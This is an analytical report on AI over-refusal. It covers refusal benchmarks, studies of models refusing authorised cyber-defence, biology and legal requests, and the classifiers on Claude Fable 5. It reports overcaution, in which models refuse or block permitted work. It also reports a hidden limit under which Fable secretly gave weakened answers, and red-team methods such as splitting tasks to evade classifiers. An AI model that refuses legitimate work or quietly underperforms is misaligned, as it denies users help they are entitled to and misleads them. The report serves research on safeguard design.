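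Adding ordinary training examples did not solve the problem. After safety training with about 22,000 of them, the model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. With just 248 harmless requests built from the cleaned-up wording, it refused 1%, but this also raised the share of harmful requests that got past the model on one test from 1.4% to 8%.

Stock apologies in refusals seem to make models refuse more safe requests. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on refusals that opened with a standard apology and then gave a reason, and the model answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. When they removed the apology from the training refusals and kept the reason, it answered 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found a similar effect without extra training. When a model's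 reply began with an apology, the model went on to refuse both safe and unsafe requests.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The largest commercial models may refuse for other reasons, and some of their refusals come from separate classifiers that this kind of training does not change.

### Requests from a student cyber-defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests for help that came out of the competition. The study covered three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. It counted every refusal as a mistake because every student had permission to do the work.

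The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means making a computer's settings more secure. It was 34.3% for analysing malware and 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities. The models refused no requests for help with reading logs.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of 11 security-sensitive words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". They refused 11.2% of other requests, so requests with these words were refused 2.72 times as often. Campbell and colleagues formed the two groups by sorting real requests according to their wording, although they describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. Students may have used these words mostly for riskier tasks, which could explain part of the gap. The percentages imply that about one request in 20 contained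 such a word.

Individual sensitive words can't fully explain the refusals. The researchers trained a program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning, and it scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only the sensitive words and any claims of authorization scored 0.572. This fits the account by Lu and colleagues, in which refusal spreads to any request the model treats as similar to a harmful one.

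The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, using a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of requests without such a phrase. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat these claims as a warning sign because attackers make them too. When the researchers rewrote refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be luck, since a refused request sometimes succeeds when resubmitted unchanged.

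The study's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both a sensitive word and a claim of authorization. It is also the study's least reliable figure, because the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests, of which roughly five were refused.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that credentials can backfire. It compares how four small open models responded to identical texts with and without an opening claim to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. The models ran with randomness turned off, so chance variation between replies could not explain a difference in refusals. On 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, the claim raised Llama 3.1's refusals in English from 18.8% to 69%. But the effect depends heavily on the model, since two of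 the four, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, refused hardly any paragraphs with or without the claim.

Campbell (2026) reports in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described an attack already under way, but that this advantage disappeared when the request included a sensitive word or a claim of authorization.

### Biology requests to 19 models

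*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unmatched requests by using 141 prompts written for the test in 47 matched sets of three. The prompts in each set request the same protein-design task for different targets. The benign version names a human protein, and the borderline version names a protein from a dangerous germ, such as the one that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use version, so called because the work could serve good or bad ends, involves a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Another 15 prompts ask openly for something harmful, and any well-designed model should refuse them.

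In May 2026 the researchers sent each of the 141 prompts five times to 19 models. A panel of three AI judges graded the answers on a five-step scale from full compliance to no usable response. Across all 141 prompts, the strict refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

| Share refused | Benign | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
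| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones. Kimi K2.6 refused the most, but it refused prompts about human proteins almost as often as prompts about toxins, so its J was 0.038 with dual-use prompts as the harmful set. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh for refusals and had the highest J, at 0.787.

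Claude got worse by this measure. Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of benign prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both refused every dual-use prompt, so J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression with no gain in safety. That is fair for the prompts they tested, but they did not test disguised requests, and a company might accept more false positives to catch those.

The odds of a refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's four models than for the others (95% confidence interval about 6 to 78). The researchers attribute this more to the access path than to the models' weights, the numbers that training produces. The access path is the whole service through which a user reaches a model, including any filters. The researchers point out that 99.8% of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they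 assigned that code automatically whenever a provider's filter had blocked the answer.

A follow-up test gives better support. Weidener and colleagues tried four sets of standing instructions on two Claude models, and both models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four. Most of these refusals were filter notices rather than text written by the model. But nobody ran the same weights without the filter, so the study can't show how much the filter and the model each contributed. This matters for fixing the problem because a company can retune a filter much faster than it can retrain a model.

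The burden also depended on the researcher's speciality. For human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

### Reweighting by real traffic

XSTest consists entirely of requests that people rarely send. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a model with an added safety filter and found that it refused 15.56% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 0.74% of ordinary maths, science and coding questions. To estimate what users would experience, each rate needs a weight equal to that kind of request's share of real traffic:

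overall refusal rate = Σ (share of traffic × refusal rate)

The shares in this table are invented, but the refusal rates are the measured ones.

| Where the model is used | Harmless requests that look dangerous | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest alone | 100% | 15.6% |
| A security company | 20% | 3.7% |
| A general chatbot | 1% | 0.9% |

The model is the same in every row, yet the first score is 17 times the last. Reweighting can also reverse a ranking. A second model that refused 5% of dangerous-looking requests and 2% of ordinary ones would score much better on XSTest, but it would refuse 2% of the chatbot's traffic, more than twice the first model's share.

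Some developers now test on real conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Beam had been less willing to answer harmless questions on sensitive subjects, but this pattern did not appear in general traffic. A few of the prompts may still be harmful, so these are not pure false positive rates. Real traffic also leaves out people who have stopped asking because they expect a refusal.

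### What a refusal costs

Weighting by traffic treats every refusal as equally bad. Suppose that on the general chatbot a refused ordinary question costs the user a minute of rewording, while a refused security question costs an hour. The security questions are only 1% of traffic, but they would account for 93% of the time lost. A proper burden score would therefore multiply each term in the formula by the cost of a refusal:

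burden per request = Σ (share of traffic × refusal rate × cost per refusal)

Nobody has measured that burden in hours or dollars, but Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often a refusal makes people give up. Models' replies are partly random, so when two users send nearly the same prompt and only one gets a refusal, comparing them is close to running an experiment. Kireyev compared such users in logs from 15 models, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompts, and checked whether each user sent another message.

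Thirteen combinations of a model and a group of users had enough data for precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered users would have exaggerated the effect. For the model Koala, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the reply. The effect also varied between groups of users of the same model. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced the share who continued by 7.6 points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

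Whether someone sends another message is a rough measure of harm. A user who rewords a question five times counts as unaffected, although she has lost more time than one who leaves. Among one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-blank messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Kireyev studied only prompts that a moderation system had rated at least slightly risky, and some of the users who sent them probably had harmful aims.

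Refusals can be more disruptive when software sends the requests, because an automated agent may stop where a person could rephrase the question. At the rates in the competition study, an agent that had to analyse a piece of malware and then harden the system would avoid refusal at both steps only 37% of the time, if refusals at the two steps were independent.

### Vague answers and unreliable judges

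A model can lower its refusal rate by giving useless answers instead of refusing. Kim and Kim call this "pseudo-compliance" and told their judge not to count it as help. Across 18 of the 19 models they tested, Weidener and colleagues found that 20% of responses to the benign prompts were refusals and roughly another 18% left out important parts or answered a different question. Counting those responses would almost double the measured burden. Some of the incomplete answers may have left out only what the user did not need, so the true figure is probably between 20% and roughly 38%.

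Judges also make mistakes. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases, then had people label 200 of the responses by hand. Phrase matching flagged half of these as refusals, while the people labeled 35% as refusals. The two methods agreed on 80% of the responses, so phrase matching wrongly flagged 35 and missed five. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper limits.

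That conclusion doesn't follow, because refusals made up a much larger share of the sample than of the full data. If the same error rates held for all 2,390 responses, about 102 of the 291 recorded refusals would be wrong, but phrase matching would also have missed about 105 real ones, so the overall refusal rate of 12.2% would hardly change. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable, because about a third of the requests recorded as refused would not have been refused.

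Phrase matching will probably get less accurate as models change how they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical, while newer models vary their wording and give reasons. AI judges are better at recognising varied refusals but can make stranger mistakes. In the follow-up to RefusalBench, one judge gave the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the responses it assessed, although many were long technical answers. The follow-up had to exclude that category from its refusal count.

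### Who gets refused

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups of users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies of invented users before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude Opus, then Anthropic's top model, refused to answer 3.61% of the time when there was no biography and almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less-educated non-native speaker of English. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap.

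The researchers also found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to the less-educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated ones. The reason given was sometimes that a question was beyond the user's experience, although Claude answered it correctly for other users. Moynihan and colleagues would count this treatment as a psychological cost, which refusal rates don't measure.

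The models are from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The biographies were mostly machine-written caricatures, and few people introduce themselves that way. But chatbots that remember details from past conversations may now have the same information without the user typing it.

Language can matter as much as education. In the court test by Kucherenko and colleagues, claiming to work for a supreme court raised the refusal rate of Apertus, an open model, from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. The English rate rose to just 3.9%, so an English-only test would have missed most of the burden.

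### When is a request benign?

All these rates assume that the testers labelled the prompts correctly, which defenders of strict safeguards can reasonably dispute. One student in the cyber-defence competition asked for a program that would scan every web app on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. The student had an honest purpose, but the program would work equally well for an attacker, and the model could not distinguish between the two. The refusal burdened the student whatever the policy, but whether it was also a mistake depends on how much risk the company should accept.

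A model's score can change greatly depending on which prompts it is expected to refuse. Weidener and colleagues calculated J twice, first counting the dual-use prompts as those a model should refuse, then the openly harmful ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.132 on the first definition and 0.922 on the second, while GPT-5.4 Mini drops from 0.379 to 0.064. Under the first definition, a model scores higher for refusing to help design a protein that binds to a toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. The researchers prefer this definition because telling matched requests apart is harder, but they acknowledge that only independent experts could say which borderline and dual-use refusals were justified.

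In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the yes-or-no label with ratings on five scales.

- **Offensive action contribution** is how much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied.
- **Offensive risk** is the harm that the attack could do.
- **Technical complexity** is the level of expertise in the answer.
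- **Defensive benefit** is how far the answer would improve security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest people ask for such things.

A request to scan private code for common weaknesses contributes little to an attack. The contribution is meaningful if the user also wants a working exploit for each weakness, and nearly total if the model must then find and attack targets. The ratings ignore what users say about themselves. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request with one introduction and carried out an identical request with another, so an attacker could get help by changing the introduction. Campbell agrees that systems shouldn't base decisions on claims typed into a prompt, but wants them to check authorization separately, as verification schemes for defenders try to do.

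The ratings do not determine what a model should refuse. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary from Irregular, where most of the researchers work, gives the example of a very strict policy that allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It warns that such a policy would probably block many useful defensive requests. Experts also had to rate the prompts by hand, and rating one prompt at a time can miss an attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking pieces.

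Even so, the ratings could make refusal tests more useful. If testers published them for every prompt, a reader who disagreed with the labels could recalculate the false positive rate under a stricter or looser policy. The fifth scale would also show which prompts are common among honest users, information needed for reweighting.

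## The Claude Fable 5 safeguards, June to November 2026

Anthropic offers one model under two names, so it can separate the effect of its filters from that of the model behind them, which RefusalBench could not do. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public and has classifiers for dangerous subjects, while Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted organisations and runs without some of those classifiers. Anthropic also loosened Fable's safeguards several times between August and November 2026 and published figures for each change.

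### A launch with most biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on June 9. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable performed as well as Mythos in the other sessions.

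Biologists could make very little use of Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus. In June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable on 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
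|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The write-up emphasises that more school biology questions were blocked than virology questions, but with 15 questions per subject, that difference could be due to chance. The absence of any blocks in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics is more informative, since it suggests that most people working outside the sensitive subjects would not have noticed the safeguards.

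The zero for computer security is less reassuring because those questions tested textbook knowledge. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable had passed his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus.

Anthropic gave its reasons in an August post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It said it knew the broad biology classifier would frustrate legitimate biologists, but the alternative, waiting for more precise safeguards, would have delayed the model for everyone by "weeks or months".

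How much biologists lost depends on what the launch is compared with. If Fable had launched without a biology classifier, they would have had a much better model for their work. If Anthropic had delayed Fable by two months, biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8, which is roughly what happened anyway, and everyone else would have had to wait too. Compared with a delay, the broad classifier burdened almost nobody. But only Anthropic knows how long the delay would have been. It could also have launched with a narrower classifier and accepted more risk.

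### A limit that users could not see

At launch, Fable also gave deliberately weakened answers when it detected requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. It did not tell users, so they could not count how often this happened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed the limit in a paragraph of a 319-page system card.

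The system card, quoted in Willison (2026), estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would affect at least 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower the share, but 0.03% is still a poor measure of the burden on the people affected.

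A hidden limit can do more damage than a refusal. A researcher who gets a refusal can try another model, but one who gets a weakened answer may spend days following bad advice. Other users also have reason to wonder whether a poor answer was an ordinary error or a result of the limit. Outside testers would struggle to estimate the limit's false positive rate, because they would have to distinguish weakened answers from ordinary errors.

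AI researchers protested within hours, including some who usually support Anthropic. The company apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the limit visible within days. Anthropic then revised the system card to say that this safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

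### Fewer blocks from August to November

A US export-control order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. When they returned on July 1, Fable had a new cybersecurity classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the order. Some users thought the model itself had got worse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer and blogger paddo (2026) recalls that an outside benchmarking firm took a day to find that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

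Anthropic then loosened the safeguards in three steps.

| Date | Change | Reduction reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1, with a narrower cybersecurity classifier | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks in early tests |

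For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. Fable could then answer most everyday questions about health and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic did not recommend Fable for professional biology research.

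The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks, so the effect on total fallbacks depends on what people use a product for. If biology caused 80% of fallbacks in a general chatbot and 10% in a coding tool, the same update would cut total fallbacks by 68% in the chatbot and 8.5% in the coding tool.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is right, total biology fallbacks fell by less than 85%, because research requests continued to fall back.

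The September reduction in cybersecurity blocks came partly from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Fable 5 was not. Blocking such a request counted as correct in August but would have counted as a false positive in September. Users get the same relief whether the policy is loosened or the classifier becomes more accurate, but only a more accurate classifier reduces the burden without letting through requests the company once wanted to stop.

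Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If those safeguards were the classifier introduced in July, and that classifier blocked more than the June one, some of the improvement reversed the July change.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. If nearly all blocks belonged to these two groups, an overall fall of 55% implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

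Multiplying the successive reductions, biology blocks would be at roughly 9% (0.15 × 0.6) of their June level, and cybersecurity blocks at roughly 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of their level before September. But the September cybersecurity figure covers only Claude Code, while the November one also covers the claude.ai chatbot and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. Blocks can also fall because specialists have given up and left.

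One test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 partly avoids the problem of users who left, because it uses cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable's classifiers could not have driven those users away. An AI grader picked out the purely defensive sessions, and Anthropic checked which of them each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's.

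### What outside testers found

Outside organisations started measuring Fable's fallbacks before its withdrawal in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, found that Fable fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Most of these were science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the rate was about 35%.

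These rates are higher than Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions, probably because benchmarks contain more hard science than everyday use does. They are also percentages of tasks rather than sessions. So they don't contradict Anthropic's figure, but they are a better guide for someone who wants to use Fable for scientific work.

Testers could count a blocked task as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer it and grade that answer. Vals AI, another testing company, did both. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which dropped its rank from second to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, its score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

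The gap on GPQA Diamond is 37.6 percentage points, which is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least that share of the test. Users with fallback lost little, because Opus could answer nearly all of these questions too. But fallback was optional for developers using Fable through the API, and those who had not turned it on would have received no answer to more than a third of the questions.

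Opus is a worse substitute for Fable on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over at least part of the work. Some of that gap may reflect task difficulty, since the tasks that triggered a fallback were not a random sample. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks involved a fallback, the combined pass rate should be 21.0%, but the rate in the article is 22.0%, which would imply a fallback rate of about 15%. The testers may have counted fallbacks and passes over different sets of tasks.

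Some of the burden came from data retention rather than blocking. Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days so it could investigate misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning tests secret, declined to run its verified tests on those terms. A count of blocked requests would not include this loss. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without the retention requirement while it built a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud.

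### One model with two sets of safeguards

The clearest evidence on how much the safeguards lower performance comes from the September release. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any difference in their scores must come from the safeguards or from chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Fable ran with its normal safeguards, and an Opus model completed the tasks they flagged.

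Chance matters here because the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic ran each task ten times with Mythos and 15 times with Fable, for 660 and 990 runs, and reports standard errors of between 1.6 and 2 points. The usual formula for a pass rate *p* over *n* runs gives similar values:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

This comes to about 1.9 points for Mythos and 1.6 for Fable. The standard error of the gap between them is

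√(1.9² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.5 points

The 5.1-point gap is therefore about two standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 10 points. The safeguards probably lowered the score, but the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to a sixth of Mythos's score.

Even the central estimate would matter to a customer choosing between models. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, 8.6 points below Mythos and 3.5 below Fable. On these figures, the safeguards removed about 60% of the new model's lead over Opus 5.

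paddo blames the cybersecurity safeguards for the gap and says that the tasks contain no cybersecurity. However, the benchmark includes computational biology, so the biology classifier may have contributed. Comparing the two models task by task would help to settle this. If Fable lost points only on tasks that a classifier interrupted, the safeguards were responsible, and the log would identify which ones.

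The previous versions' scores were closer together, at about 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5, even though Fable 5's safeguards intervened more often. The gap may have grown since then by chance, or because the main model improved. Suppose a safeguard diverts 10% of tasks to a fallback model that solves 40% of them. The overall score falls by one point if the main model would have solved 50% of those tasks, and by three points if a better main model would have solved 70%. Anthropic was still using Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity fallbacks with Fable 5.2 in November, so each fallback may have lowered the score by more, even as fallbacks became less frequent.

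### Testing the model or the whole system

Anthropic's published over-refusal rates are close to zero, but they cover only the model's own refusals, because Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers that screen real traffic. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports rates of 0% on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages.

The difference was very large for Fable 5, which had over-refusal rates of 0.01% and 0.59% on the same kind of test but, with its classifiers running, blocked 36% of exam questions in the outside probe in June. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the classifiers because the question sets differ and half of the probe's questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine. Still, readers could not have told from the over-refusal rates that Fable 5 was refusing school biology questions.

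Testing the model alone is still useful to engineers, for example to check the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model on claude.ai. Those instructions raised over-refusal from 0% to 0.34% and the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%. The safety gain seems to justify the extra refusals, at least on these test prompts.

A user needs the rate for the whole system. Anthropic could provide it by sending the same harmless prompts through the model alone and through the full service, then publishing both rates. The difference would be the classifiers' share of the burden.

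Anthropic did test the full system, with classifiers and fallbacks on, in about 720 simulated investigations of the model's behaviour. Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse on several measures when it could fall back, because the fallback model sometimes behaved worse. The fallback model was also less capable of helping an attacker, so the danger may not have grown. Testing Fable 5.1 alone could not have revealed the drop in scores.

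### Why a session average misleads for agents

An average of under 5% of sessions can hide a serious problem for long jobs. If each request has a probability *p* of a false positive, and flags are independent of each other, then

chance of at least one interruption in *n* requests = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This table uses an invented rate of 0.5% per request.

| Requests in the session | Chance of at least one interruption |
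|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

If 97% of sessions are chats with five requests and 3% are agent jobs with 200, 4.3% of all sessions have a fallback. The company could truthfully report that fewer than 5% of sessions have one, even though the safeguards interrupt nearly two-thirds of the agent jobs. For the safeguards to interrupt only 5% of those jobs, the rate per request would have to be about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

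When the false-positive rate falls, the share of long jobs that are interrupted falls by a smaller percentage. If the rate fell by 60%, from 0.5% to 0.2% of requests, the share of 200-request jobs with at least one interruption would fall by about half, from 63% to 33%.

Flags cluster on certain subjects, so they interrupt fewer jobs than evenly spread flags would, but the interruptions fall on fewer users. Agents also read much more text than people type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message. An accounting agent could therefore trigger a block by opening a web page that covers a flagged subject.

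One fallback can also affect many answers. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, and the same flagged text may then trigger another switch. A count of fallbacks would include only one event even if Opus wrote the next 50 answers. In the June probe, Claude Code returned an error instead of falling back, and according to the write-up, a single block could stop a larger job involving several agents.

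### Who pays for a blocked request

As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for some of the requests it blocked, depending on the subject and on when the block happened.

- If a biology, distillation or AI-development classifier blocks a request before Fable starts to answer, the user pays for it.
- Blocks for other reasons, including cybersecurity, are free if Fable has not started to answer.
- If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and for the text that Fable had already produced.
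- If Opus then answers, the user also pays for that answer at Opus prices, with a credit towards the cost of loading the conversation into a new model.

Fable costs $10 per million input tokens, the pieces of words that models process. If a researcher submits 200,000 tokens of papers on vaccine design and the biology classifier blocks the request, she could pay up to $2 without getting an answer from Fable, plus the cost of the Opus answer. Anthropic says it charges for early blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, in which people send many requests to see what gets through. It limits these charges to the subjects with the lowest false positive rates.

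That is a sensible way to limit wrongful charges, but it does little for the vaccine researcher. Anthropic blocks dual-use biology on purpose, so it may not count her request as a false positive, and she still pays for a safeguard meant to stop someone else.

### Whether protection held as blocks fell

Anthropic reports that the safeguards stayed about as strong while the number of blocks fell. It tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model, learn which ones the safeguards blocked, and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. On a separate set of harmful cybersecurity examples, its classifiers caught practically all of them, so the test could no longer distinguish a strong classifier from a stronger one.

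Outside contractors did not find a general way past the safeguards either. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable to reproduce attacks on known vulnerabilities. It reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work and that in the other ten, the testers had split the job into pieces that looked harmless. Four of those ten led to a working attack, each time with help from a second, less capable model. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

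These tests measured Fable 5.1 against its own, looser policy. Gray Swan's attacker also got it to identify vulnerabilities in code, which did not count as a failure because Anthropic now allowed it. Some of those answers probably would have counted as failures under Fable 5's rules. So the results support the claim that Fable 5.1 enforces its rules as well as Fable 5 enforced its own, but they do not show that it gives attackers no more help than Fable 5 did.

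The June launch is also a reason for caution about pre-release testing. Before the launch, participants in Anthropic's bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on many different tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. The technique that led to the export-control order came to light within days of the release. That technique could have alarmed the government without being universal, so the bounty result could have been correct and still too reassuring.

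Anthropic says the Fable 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, despite 55% fewer blocks. Outside testers could check this by running the same attacks on both versions and scoring the answers under the same policy, so that a change in the rules is not mistaken for a change in accuracy.

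## Restricted access to frontier models

When a government or company withholds a whole model, users lose every answer it would have given, even to harmless questions, whereas a classifier that blocks a request takes away only one answer or leaves it to a weaker model. A false positive rate can't measure the loss from withholding a model, because users can't send it any requests.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

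On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models (Fortune, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Americans lost access even though the order didn't apply to them, much as honest customers lose bank accounts when it is too expensive to check them individually.

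*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on countries that depend on foreign AI, cites legal commentators who consider this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. Earlier controls applied to chips and transfers of model weights.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the strongest one the public could use. How much users lost depended on their work. Programmers lost a better coding model, but biologists lost very little because Fable was already sending most biology requests to Opus.

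On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. There were about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable returned for everyone on July 1, with a new classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable until July 7, after which they had to buy credits.

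The government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on government power to halt AI systems, cites news reports of the staggered release on June 26 and the delayed public release on July 9. Most customers therefore waited about two weeks. Their loss is hard to estimate because there is no earlier period when they used the model to compare with. Comparing them with the vetted partners would not solve the problem, since OpenAI and the government did not choose partners at random.

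### How to measure the loss

The June withdrawal is easier to study because access stopped and restarted on known dates that users did not choose. An interrupted time series tests whether an outcome jumps on such dates. In its simplest form,

output on day *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cS*ₜ + error

where *a* is the starting level, *b* is the daily trend, and *S*ₜ is 1 during the suspension and 0 on other days. The estimate of *c* is the change in daily output while the model was off. Suppose a team would normally finish 50 tasks a day but finishes 47 during the suspension. Then *c* is −3, and the loss over 19 days is 57 tasks.

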